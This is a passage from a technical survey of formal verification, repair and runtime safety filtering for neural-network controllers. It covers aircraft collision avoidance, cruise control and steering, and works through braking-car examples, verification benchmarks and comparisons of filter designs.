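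None of these properties covers whether the aircraft will avoid a collision. That depends on how the aircraft responds to a series of advisories, so checking it requires a closed-loop analysis. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted one for the system's full operating range. They made the task easier for the controller by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, and a state is unsafe if they are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

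The method works backwards from the collisions. It divides the unsafe set into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the difference in height is changing. For each small set, it calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier if the system had given a particular advisory. This calculation is exact because the equations of motion are linear when the turn rate is constant.

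They then ran the networks to check whether the system would really have given that advisory, and discarded the states where it would not. They repeated this until they arrived at a permitted starting state or had no states left. Having no states left proves that the system can't reach that part of the unsafe set.

Bak and Tran rounded the states to a grid before running the networks, so that the number of states was finite. A collision found with rounded states could be an artefact of the rounding, so they replayed each one with the original networks and refined the grid if the collision disappeared.

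The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that took it back into that path.

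In many of the collisions, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the system safe within that range by checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision.

The collisions are strong evidence against the prototype, since it failed under ideal conditions. The proof is much narrower because it checks for collisions only once a second and applies to the controller with rounded inputs, not to the original. An engineer could remove the second limitation by building the same rounding into the controller. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, because the controller would then behave like a large lookup table, and the method works for networks of any size or type.

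They also tested how well random simulation would have found the same faults, using 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the difference in height was changing, all 100 batches together contained only about seven collisions, so at least 93 batches had none. A batch without a collision supports the claim that fewer than two encounters in a million end in one, which is correct here, but it would not have revealed that the system can steer an aircraft into a collision.

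### Estimating probabilities

When a verifier cannot prove that a controller is safe, it can still estimate how likely the controller is to fail. Some methods do this for single decisions. For example, PT-LiRPA (Marzari et al.) extends linear bounds to put an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action within a region, without assuming a particular kind of sensor noise. Other methods sample whole trajectories, or calculate probabilities in a simplified model of the closed loop, and give a guarantee with a stated level of confidence.

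These methods can also help locate failures. An engineer repairing or retraining a controller benefits from knowing every state in which it outputs a forbidden action, not just one counterexample. Computing this set exactly is even harder than ordinary verification. For a collision-avoidance network that commands climbs and descents, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method, RF-ProVe, found 90.5 per cent of the unsafe states in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

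On a harder task, in which one aircraft has to join another in formation, RF-ProVe found 90 per cent of the unsafe states in 66 seconds. PREMAP, a method that makes no such errors, found 79 per cent in 656 seconds. Finding these states is useful for debugging, but neither result proves that the remaining states are safe, since both methods missed some unsafe ones.

### What current tools can handle

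Researchers compare network verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each with its own time limit. The table shows some of the benchmarks, including four that concern control.

| Benchmark | Purpose of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Total time limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilising a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0.6 |
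| Cersyve | Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 0.3 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 6.0 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15.0 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 5.6 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 6.0 |

Verification has become much faster. Reluplex needed nearly three hours per network for its slowest group of ACAS Xu proofs, whereas the competition allows about two minutes per problem on average. Verifying certificates is getting faster too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from the developers of α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, that a new technique can more than halve the time needed to verify Lyapunov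 functions.

The table doesn't show that tools could verify a controller with 138 million parameters, the size of its largest network. Each of that network's problems concerns small changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas a controller has to be safe over its whole operating range. The four control benchmarks have at most six inputs. The transformers are also far smaller than those in normal use, because the benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

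A verifier can itself contain mistakes. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was written over two months with an AI coding assistant. The competition discourages false results by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple way to check a proof, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

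All these problems concern one network at a time, without the repeated interaction of a closed loop. Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for closed-loop verification an open problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, does have a category for systems controlled by neural networks. But results are hard to compare across different models, time horizons and starting sets.

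The number of state variables seems to be the main limit on closed-loop verification. Bak and Tran described an encounter with five numbers, plus the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. When they fixed both speeds, leaving three numbers, the number of cases fell to 38,400 and the proof took one minute. An earlier method needed 227 hours of processor time for a similar but simpler system.

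Controllers with memory are also difficult to verify because their actions depend on an internal state built up from everything they have observed. A verifier has to work out which internal states can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that current methods over-approximate this set, so they may report counterexamples that no real sequence of observations could produce.

Engineers therefore have to expect timeouts and undecided results, especially for large regions. An undecided result leaves open whether the controller is safe. The engineer can allow more time, split the region further, or verify a smaller operating range, as Bak and Tran did with the aircraft's speed.

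Repeating a proof after every change to the weights was a serious obstacle when proving a single property took 110 hours, but it matters less for a small controller that a tool can verify in minutes. A proof could also cover every network whose weights are close enough to the verified ones. The latest version of NNV, another tool in the competition, can analyse such weight changes.

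## Repairing a controller that fails verification

Sun and Shoukry criticized verification for assessing a controller without producing a safe one. An engineer can still use information from a failed proof to change the controller, and how much information there is depends on how the proof failed.

### What a failed proof provides

A counterexample shows that the fault is real, but not how far it extends. For the policy that brakes at 42 metres, a verifier might return a single approach at 25 m/s. Some verifiers can instead return the whole faulty region, here every approach speed above about 20.5 m/s. An undecided verdict gives the least information, usually only a box of states that might lead to the unsafe set.

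Even a clear counterexample doesn't show which action to change. Suppose another policy decides every half second, holds 20 m/s until the gap is 30 metres, and then brakes fully. At 30 metres the car is already in the losing set and two seconds from a collision, and no action from then on can prevent it. The mistake was the previous decision, at 40 metres, where full braking would have stopped the car just as it touched the obstacle. So the repair has to change an action two and a half seconds before the collision.

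### Retraining on counterexamples

The most obvious repair is to reuse the counterexample-guided loop from certificate training, this time retraining the finished controller on a corrected action for each counterexample. Training on a single point may correct the network only at or very near that point, so *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), which retrains a controller together with its certificate, samples several points near each counterexample.

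Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that the repair loop always ends for linear regression and single ReLU neurons, but can run forever when a ReLU network has to meet a specification over an unbounded set of inputs. They left open whether it always ends for bounded inputs, which controllers normally have. The loop caused few problems in their experiments. Repkair was faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one, even though using the worst one often took fewer rounds.

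*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) warns that retraining can go back and forth between safety properties, satisfying one but undoing another.

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that computes every region of inputs that leads to a forbidden output. The method adds the corners of these regions to the training data, each paired with the nearest permitted output, and retrains the network. Of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, 11 broke at least one of three properties. Retraining repaired all 11, nine of them in under a minute, and no repair broke another property. Accuracy fell on only one network, by 0.31 percentage points.

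Yang and colleagues think the repairs didn't interfere because the regions their properties cover are far apart. A braking car is a harder case, because the states where it must brake border those where it need not. The aircraft properties also concern only single decisions, like the properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

Retraining for closed-loop safety has had less success. *Failing with Grace* (2021) used reachable sets to retrain three robot controllers. The volume of starting states that might leave the safe set fell by 85, 54 and 31 per cent, but never to zero, and the training loss rose each time.

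Retraining can at least change what the controller does before the failure. *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (2020) tests a controller from 10,000 random starting states and creates new training runs from the first k states of every failed run. It leaves out the last states because too little time remains in the run to judge them. For the car, the training data would then include the decision at 40 metres. But the method checks its result by more testing, so it provides no proof.

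### Patching single decisions

An engineer who knows what the network should output in a given state can change the network much more precisely. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) alters the weights of one layer, using a linear program to find the smallest change that gives the required outputs for a list of states. REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network that is active almost only in the flat-sided region of inputs containing the fault.

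Both methods need someone to supply the right output, but in the car example no right output exists at 30 metres and 20 m/s. At 40 metres, holding the speed passes a check that covers only one decision ahead, because the car reaches 30 metres without a collision. Single-decision repair therefore works only if the engineer already knows the losing set, or if the system can still avoid failure at the last moment.

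The example in *Safe-by-Repair* is of the second kind. Santa Cruz and colleagues use an architecture in which each linear piece of the controller has its own parameters, so they can change the piece active at the counterexample. They also limit the change so that a set of states they had already verified stays safe for a fixed number of steps. They tested this on a simulated car heading at 0.3 m/s towards a forbidden region one millimetre away. The repair took about eight seconds of computation, and the car stayed out of the region. However, the repaired controller turns the car at roughly 570 degrees a second, according to their published coefficients. This is possible in their simple model, but a real car would have had to turn much earlier.

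### How ReachECO repairs whole trajectories

Kresse and colleagues designed a procedure, ReachECO, that finds the earlier decision automatically. The name comes from "engineering change order", the circuit-design term for a small change to an existing circuit. ReachECO works on the same cell-based controllers that they use for verification, and can start with the unsafe set as the only known part of the losing set.

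1. Compute the boxes of states that the controller can reach, one decision at a time. A box fails if its action might lead into the unsafe set before the next decision, or into the known losing set by then.
2. For each failing box, search for another action that avoids this and leaves a safe action in every box it might lead to.
3. If there is none, go back to the preceding box and search again, looking one decision further ahead. If every action from a box leads into the known losing set, add the box to that set.
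4. Once every failure has a safe continuation, use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements collected so far, staying close to the original controller.
5. Apply the changes and return to step 1, starting from the earliest decision they affect.

For the car that brakes at 30 metres, step 1 fails when the gap is zero and the car is still moving at 10 m/s. The search goes back through gaps of 5.6, 12.5, 20.6 and 30 metres without finding a safe action. At 40 metres, it checks six decisions ahead, and full braking passes.

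Braking at 4.5 m/s² could also pass, because after those three seconds the car is still 25 centimetres short of the obstacle, but it is moving at 6.5 m/s and will crash. If the solver chose this action, the next forward pass would find the collision and the repair would continue. Recording losing states saves time because the search can reject such an action without following it to the crash.

Step 4 is necessary because separate repairs can conflict. A vehicle approaching an obstacle on one trajectory might need to steer left in a certain cell, while on another trajectory it needs to steer right in the same cell. ReachECO then goes back further along at least one of the trajectories to find a solution that doesn't depend on that cell.

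Kresse and colleagues use controllers that learn by gradient descent, as neural networks do, but run as digital circuits made of small lookup tables. The finished patch is an extra piece of circuit that corrects the controller's action in the repaired cells and leaves it unchanged everywhere else.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound. If it returns a controller, no trajectory from the starting states enters the unsafe set within the verified number of steps. If the reachable set also stops growing, the guarantee holds for all time.

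The repair procedure provably ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown". With finitely many cells and actions, there are finitely many possible controllers, and each failure rules out the current one. This argument doesn't apply to retraining, because weights vary continuously. The proof assumes that the constraint solver always finds a solution when one exists.

ReachECO is complete only relative to its verifier and search. If some assignment of one available action to each cell would pass the verifier's checks, ReachECO is certain to find a certified controller, provided its search tries the necessary actions. It may therefore return "unknown" even though a safe controller exists, because the boxes were too loose, the cells too large or the list of actions too short.

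### Results on cruise control

In the main experiment, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap and the relative speed v, and a collision is avoidable if the gap exceeds v²/200, the same kind of formula as for the braking car. The 200 comes from a maximum braking rate of 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the numbers are unrealistic for a real road.

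Kresse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five controllers, which collided in 12 to 33 per cent of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them as safe for all time from starting states covering about 96 per cent of the relevant safe region. The controllers' mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the training reward heavily penalised collisions.

Using the losing set made verification and repair much faster. With starting gaps of up to 30 metres, they took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO recorded no losing states, and 29 seconds when it recorded them as it went. They took 11 seconds with part of the losing set computed beforehand, and 3 seconds with the exact losing set.

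The table gives the results for gaps of up to 100 metres. Two of the alternatives retrain a controller on the cases that failed verification, with full braking as the correct action. STLGym, by Hamilton and others, continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the smallest gap so far.

| Method | Knows the losing set | Certified | Time (seconds) | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
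| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8% |
| Retraining, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 | 97% |
| Retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 88 | 1% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 | 13% |
| STLGym, ReLU network | No | No | 47 | 41% |

Retraining produced certified controllers when it was given the losing set, so the case against it is weaker than STLGym's failure suggests. Retraining changed the action in far more states, but that count includes tiny changes, and for the ReLU network the average change was the same size as ReachECO's. REASSURE changed the action in the fewest states, partly because its network was safer to begin with, but the verifier could not handle the patched network.

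None of the five STLGym training runs produced a certified controller. At every checkpoint, Kresse and colleagues found collisions in sampled runs that started near the edge of the losing set, so they didn't attempt a proof.

ReachECO's result without the losing set also relied on some prior knowledge. At 100 metres the search had to look at least 11 decisions ahead, and with 11 possible actions at each there are about 285 billion sequences. Kresse and colleagues found it infeasible to search them all, so they let the search try only full braking, which is known to be the safe response in cruise control. Choosing a suitable short list of actions would be harder for a vehicle that could also swerve.

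### Faults that sampling did not find

In another experiment, called Car2D, a simulated car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third time step. ReachECO produced a certified controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells.

The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues suggest that either the original controller had rare faults that sampling missed, or the verifier's boxes included states that the car could never reach. Merging boxes can cause false alarms, so when a merged box fails, ReachECO can repeat the step without merging and discard the failure if it doesn't recur. Even without merging, the boxes can include unreachable states, which can lead ReachECO to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

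Such a repair is usually harmless if it affects only a few cells that the car rarely or never enters. However, such repairs make the number of repaired cells a poor measure of how unsafe the original controller was.

A spacecraft docking task shows the same ambiguity. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it nears the dock, and the proof has to cover more than 850 time steps. One controller was safe in all sampled runs but needed changes to 5 cells, while another needed none. A third was unsafe in about a quarter of runs from the starting region, and ReachECO certified it after changing 3,309 cells. That is less than 0.001 per cent of its cells, but storing and selecting the corrections nearly doubled the size of the circuit.

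The three tasks have two to four state variables each, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important challenge ahead. The method also requires a controller that assigns one action to each cell. An engineer with an ordinary neural network would have to either train a new controller of this type first or retrain the network without the guarantee that the repair will end.

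## How runtime safety filters work

A runtime safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. In every control cycle, it either passes on the action the controller proposes or sends a different one. The filter needs only this proposed action from the controller, whereas verifying or repairing a controller requires access to its internals.

### Why filtering keeps a system safe

Filters come from several research traditions, but Hsu and colleagues show that they share one structure. Each filter has a fallback policy, such as full braking, and a safe set, which contains states from which the fallback keeps the system safe. A monitor checks whether the proposed action could take the system out of this set. If it could, an intervention rule chooses another action.

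The proof of safety is an induction over control cycles:

1. The system starts in the safe set.
2. In each cycle, the monitor accepts an action only if every state it could lead to, under any disturbance the model allows, is in the safe set.
3. If the proposed action fails this test, the filter applies one that passes. At least one exists, because the fallback can keep the system in the set.
4. The next state is therefore in the safe set too, and steps 2 and 3 apply again.

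This argument does not depend on the learned controller, so the controller can be a black box, such as a network of any size whose weights only its supplier has seen. The proposed actions could even come from a human operator, a case that *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) explicitly includes.

Like a sound verifier, the monitor must reject every unsafe action, though it may also reject some safe ones. The fallback might never run, because the filter only has to keep it available.

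A filter with the largest possible safe set overrides an action only if the action could lead into the losing set. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy running under such a filter performs as well as the best safe policy. Engineers could then design the filter without knowing the task, and train the policy without considering safety. For most robots of practical interest, however, nobody can compute this filter, so each family of methods approximates it differently.

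| Family | Source of the safe set | Computation in each cycle | Replacement for a rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Analysis of a backup controller | A test of whether the system is about to leave the set | The backup controller's action |
| Shield | Backward search through a discrete model | A check of each candidate action | Another permitted action |
| Barrier function | A function found by hand, optimisation or training | A small optimisation problem | The nearest action that meets the barrier condition |
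| Hamilton-Jacobi | Dynamic programming on a grid | The value of the next state | The action with the highest value |
| Model predictive shielding | Never written down | A simulation of the fallback | The fallback's action |
| Predictive filter | Never written down | An optimised plan | The first action of the plan |

### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers and a switch. One controller performs well but nobody has proved it safe, while the other is simple enough to analyse. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without trusting the new version. It suits learned controllers because engineers can use them without trusting them either.

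Suppose the braking car is 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². If the car chooses a new action after 0.1 seconds, it will then be 58 metres from the obstacle at 20.1 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 40.4 metres, so the switch passes the action unchanged. If the car holds each action for a full second, it will be only 39.5 metres away at 21 m/s and will need 44.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore hands control to the backup, which brakes fully.

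For a system without such a simple formula, engineers can look for a region that the system provably never leaves under the backup controller. Wabersich and colleagues do this for a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. The pendulum must stay within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of vertical and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second, and the motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres. The backup is a standard linear controller, which sets the torque to a weighted sum of the angle and the speed. Its safe set is an ellipse of angles and speeds, made as large as possible without the backup needing more torque than the motor can supply. The ellipse comes from a linear approximation of the pendulum, so the researchers also check numerically that the full nonlinear motion stays inside it.

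One test gave the switch a deliberately bad input. For six seconds, the proposed torque stayed at its maximum but reversed direction every two seconds. The pendulum stayed safe, but near the edge of the ellipse the torque switched rapidly between the two controllers' values. Engineers call this chattering, and it is undesirable in practice.

The ellipse is also small, covering about 17 per cent of the permitted angles and speeds, based on its published coefficients. No controller could keep some of the remaining states safe, because the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum still at more than about 0.15 radians. But a switch based on one simple controller also excludes states that a better controller could keep safe. Wabersich and colleagues use barrier functions to smooth the torque, and Hamilton-Jacobi and predictive methods to enlarge the safe set.

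### Shields: safety rules written in logic

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a car might have to stay below 10 m/s after a warning light comes on, until it has stopped once. The current gap and speed don't show whether this rule applies. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators for "always", "next" and "until".

A shield is a filter built from a formula of this kind and a model with finitely many states. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of the relevant history. For the warning light, the automaton needs only two modes, "normal" and "restricted". Each combined state consists of a gap, a speed and a mode. The software starts from the combined states that break the rule and works backwards to find every state from which no action is certain to avoid them, much as Sun and Shoukry mark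 cells. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in that set.

Alshiekh and others published the best-known version for reinforcement learning in 2018. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, the learner supplies several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random. Because the shield relies on the learner's ranking, the method also works for actions with no natural distance between them, such as "turn left" and "stop".

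The main limitation is the size of the discrete model. Krasowski and colleagues note that the time to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method is suitable only for small state spaces. Checking at runtime takes less computation, which grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Barrier-function filters

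A certificate for a finished controller only has to show that the barrier function h rises wherever it equals zero. A barrier-function filter applies a condition throughout the safe set, and so limits how fast the system may approach the edge:

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

The left side is again the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge.

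For the car, h = d − v²/10, and an acceleration a changes it at a rate of −v − va/5. With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition is

−v − va/5 ≥ −0.5h

which, for a moving car, means

a ≤ 2.5h/v − 5

At 60 metres and 20 m/s, h is 20, so the acceleration may be at most −2.5 m/s². If the policy proposes +1 m/s², the filter changes it to −2.5 m/s², the nearest permitted value. A switch that decides every 0.1 seconds would pass the same proposal unchanged.

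The barrier filter therefore overrides some safe actions, but it brakes more smoothly than the switch. If the policy keeps proposing to hold 20 m/s, the filter begins to brake at 80 metres, and its braking builds up gradually but stays below 4 m/s². The switch does nothing until the gap is close to 40 metres and then brakes at the full 5 m/s². A larger γ makes the filter behave more like the switch. With γ = 5, it would begin to brake at 44 metres.

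The filter lets the car complete its task. Near the obstacle, the condition allows the car to creep forward at about half the remaining gap per second, so at 2 metres it may still move at about 1 m/s.

Most machines have several actions to set, such as the speeds of a drone's four rotors. If each action affects the motion in proportion to its size, the barrier condition is linear in the actions. Finding the closest permitted combination is then a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. While the car is in the safe set, a solution always exists because the limit on a is never below −5, but other systems may not always have one.

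The condition applies to continuous time, but a real controller holds each action for a short period. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires γ to be less than one divided by the length of a control cycle, so a car that decides every 0.1 seconds could use any γ below 10 per second. They treat the rate at which h changes as constant within a cycle, and note that practical filters typically add a small margin to cover the difference.

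Finding h is the harder problem. Researchers derive it by hand, search for it among polynomials or learn it from expert demonstrations. Hsu and colleagues write that these approaches tend to work only for restricted types of system and scale poorly to complex robots.

### ShieldNN: a barrier filter for steering

ShieldNN, by Ferlez and colleagues, is a barrier-function filter despite its name. It steers a four-wheeled vehicle around a stationary obstacle, and must keep the vehicle more than R metres from the obstacle's centre. If r is the distance to the centre and ξ is the vehicle's angle relative to the obstacle, the barrier function is

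h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R − 1/r

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the angle matters. In the experiments, R was 4 metres and σ was 0.48. The safe set then begins at 4 metres for a vehicle driving directly away from the obstacle, but at 7.7 metres for one driving straight at it, which needs room to turn.

Speed does not appear in h, so the filter can correct only the steering. This works on the kinematic bicycle model, which Ferlez and colleagues use, because a vehicle in this model can turn equally tightly at any speed.

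The filter is built in two stages. A verification algorithm first checks that for every angle ξ, at least one available steering angle meets the barrier condition. With a suitable γ, any steering angle that is safe at the edge of the safe set is also safe further out, so the algorithm needs to check only the edge. It also confirms that the safe steering angles form an interval. A second algorithm then constructs a small ReLU network that outputs a steering angle just inside one end of this interval, and symmetry gives the other end. At runtime, the filter passes any proposed steering angle between the two ends and moves any other to the nearer end, without having to solve an optimisation problem.

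Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a curved road with stationary pedestrians at random positions. They used PPO to train three controllers, one without obstacles, one with obstacles, and one with both obstacles and the filter. Each controller then drove 200 test episodes without the filter and 200 with it.

| Training | Episodes with a hit, no filter | Episodes with a hit, filter | Track completed, no filter | Track completed, filter |
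|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% | 8% | 99% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% | 62% | 100% |

Ferlez and colleagues report that the filter reduced collisions by 99.4 to 100 per cent. The result is most impressive for the controller trained without obstacles, because its own policy did not help it avoid them. The filter also made the vehicle more useful, since a collision ends the episode. When they moved the pedestrians to positions unlike those in training, collision rates were between 34 and 79.5 per cent without the filter and again at most 0.5 per cent with it.

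The proof rules out collisions, so even one shows that the simulated vehicle doesn't match the model, as Ferlez and colleagues also suspect. The turning circle is one likely mismatch. At full steering, the model turns with a radius of about 4.5 metres, which at 40 km/h would require a sideways acceleration of nearly three times gravity. A collision was possible only within 2.3 metres of an obstacle's centre, so the 4-metre radius around it left some room for error.

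The controller trained with the filter collected 28 per cent more reward than the one trained with obstacles but no filter, because fewer of its episodes ended early. But it hit the curb in 30 per cent of episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the other controller, because the filter steers away from obstacles and does not account for the roadside. It also hit far more obstacles once the filter was off, as the table shows.

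### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the largest safe set instead of relying on someone to find a suitable function. They model the problem as a game between the controller, which steers the system away from the unsafe set, and the disturbance, which pushes the system toward it. Hsu and colleagues trace this approach to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs showed that you can answer the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader by calculating how close the pursuer can get if both play as well as possible.

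The method starts with a margin function g(x) that is negative inside the unsafe set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state x, if the controller acts as well as possible against the worst disturbance. The computer starts with V = g and updates it repeatedly at every state:

V_new(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_old(f(x, u, w)) }

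Each update extends the calculation one step further into the future. For the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, with decisions every half second and the gap as its margin, the value starts at 30. Full braking is the best action, so successive updates lower the value to 20.6, 12.5, 5.6, 0, −4.4, −7.5, −9.4 and −10, where it stays. The negative result means that the state is in the losing set. The car would need another 10 metres beyond the face of the obstacle to stop.

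The general formula for this value is d − v²/10, which was also the car's barrier function. More generally, Hsu and colleagues explain that V is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth enough, so an engineer can combine the largest safe set with the gradual intervention of a barrier filter.

The usual Hamilton-Jacobi filter passes the policy's action if V will be at least zero in the next state under every possible disturbance, and otherwise applies the action that maximizes the worst-case V. It intervenes only near the edge of the largest safe set, but it can chatter there, switching rapidly between the policy's action and its own, if the policy's actions keep pushing the system out of the set.

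The computer stores V on a grid, so the memory and time needed grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put it at four. A neural network can approximate V for larger systems, but the resulting filter has no guarantee unless something else checks its decisions.

### Predictive filters

In each cycle, a predictive filter checks whether the system could still reach safety from the state it is about to enter, so the filter does not need to compute the safe set in advance.

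Model predictive shielding does this by simulation. The engineer supplies a fallback and a small set that is obviously safe, such as the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle. The filter simulates the proposed action for one cycle and then the fallback. It passes the action if the simulated system reaches the small set without entering the unsafe set. Otherwise, it applies the fallback, which an earlier simulation has shown to work from the current state.

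Suppose the car chooses an action every half second, and its policy proposes holding 20 m/s at a gap of 52 metres. In the simulation, the gap shrinks to 42 metres before the fallback begins. The car then needs 40 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the gap were 48 metres, the filter would reject the same action because only 38 metres would remain for stopping.

These simulations define the safe set implicitly, and its size depends on the fallback and the length of the simulation. If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter intervenes much earlier. If the simulation covers only three seconds of full braking, the filter will reject every action that would leave the car above 15 m/s, even if the nearest obstacle is a kilometre away.

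A single simulation is enough only if the model is exact. With bounded disturbances, the filter has to compute the reachable set under the fallback and check that all of it ends up in the small safe set. If the brakes could deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², for example, the filter would have to allow 50 metres for stopping from 20 m/s.

The same idea can handle obstacles the robot hasn't detected yet. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot that explores an unknown building and treats all unexplored space as a possible obstacle. Its filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the known free space. The robot stays safe as long as nothing in the building moves, because the known free space can then only grow. By the same rule, a car with 50 metres of visibility in fog could drive at up to about 22 m/s.

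Filters based on model predictive control (MPC) search for a plan instead of testing a fixed fallback. At each cycle, an optimiser looks for a sequence of actions that avoids the unsafe set, ends in the small safe set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. The filter applies that first action, then plans again in the next cycle. If the optimiser can't find a plan, the filter continues with the rest of the previous one.

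An MPC filter usually changes the action less than switching to the fallback does. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and its policy outputs an action that would hold that speed for half a second. Model predictive shielding would reject this action and brake at 5 m/s². An MPC filter would brake at about 2.4 m/s² for that half second, which still leaves enough room to stop at 5 m/s² afterwards.

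To deal with disturbances, tube MPC surrounds the plan with a region, the tube, that contains every possible deviation. The optimiser keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles by treating them as larger than they are. Hsu and colleagues warn that this optimisation can take too much computation for systems with many variables or complicated constraints. Reachability-based trajectory design reduces runtime computation by calculating the possible deviations in advance for a family of standard manoeuvres. The filter then only has to rule out manoeuvres that could not end in a safe stop.

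### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by what they do to the action, regardless of how the filters obtain the safe set. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. The substitute can be the fallback's action or a random choice from the safe actions. Action projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

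These rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the car's policy assigns a probability of 50 per cent to accelerating, 30 per cent to holding its speed and 20 per cent to braking, and that accelerating is unsafe.

| Rule | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with the fallback (braking) | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 55% | 45% |
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 80% | 20% |
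| Masking | 60% | 40% |

Masking keeps the policy's relative preference for holding over braking, because it only rescales the remaining probabilities. But it requires identifying all the safe actions in advance, whereas replacement with a fallback requires only one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the policy's full range of actions down to a safe range with the same midpoint. This would not work for the car at 60 metres and 20 m/s, because its full range has a midpoint of −1.5 m/s² and the barrier condition permits nothing above −2.5 m/s².

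A benchmark compared the three rules on a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, using five reinforcement learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Every rule used the same safe set, so the comparison isolates the effect of the intervention. All the filtered learners stayed safe throughout training, while the unfiltered ones violated the limits. On average, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on the quadrotor and intervened least often. Penalising interventions during training improved replacement and projection further.

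The ranking differed between algorithms. The table gives the mean reward of quadrotor policies trained without a penalty, using two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one that chooses actions from a fixed list. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Rule | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 |
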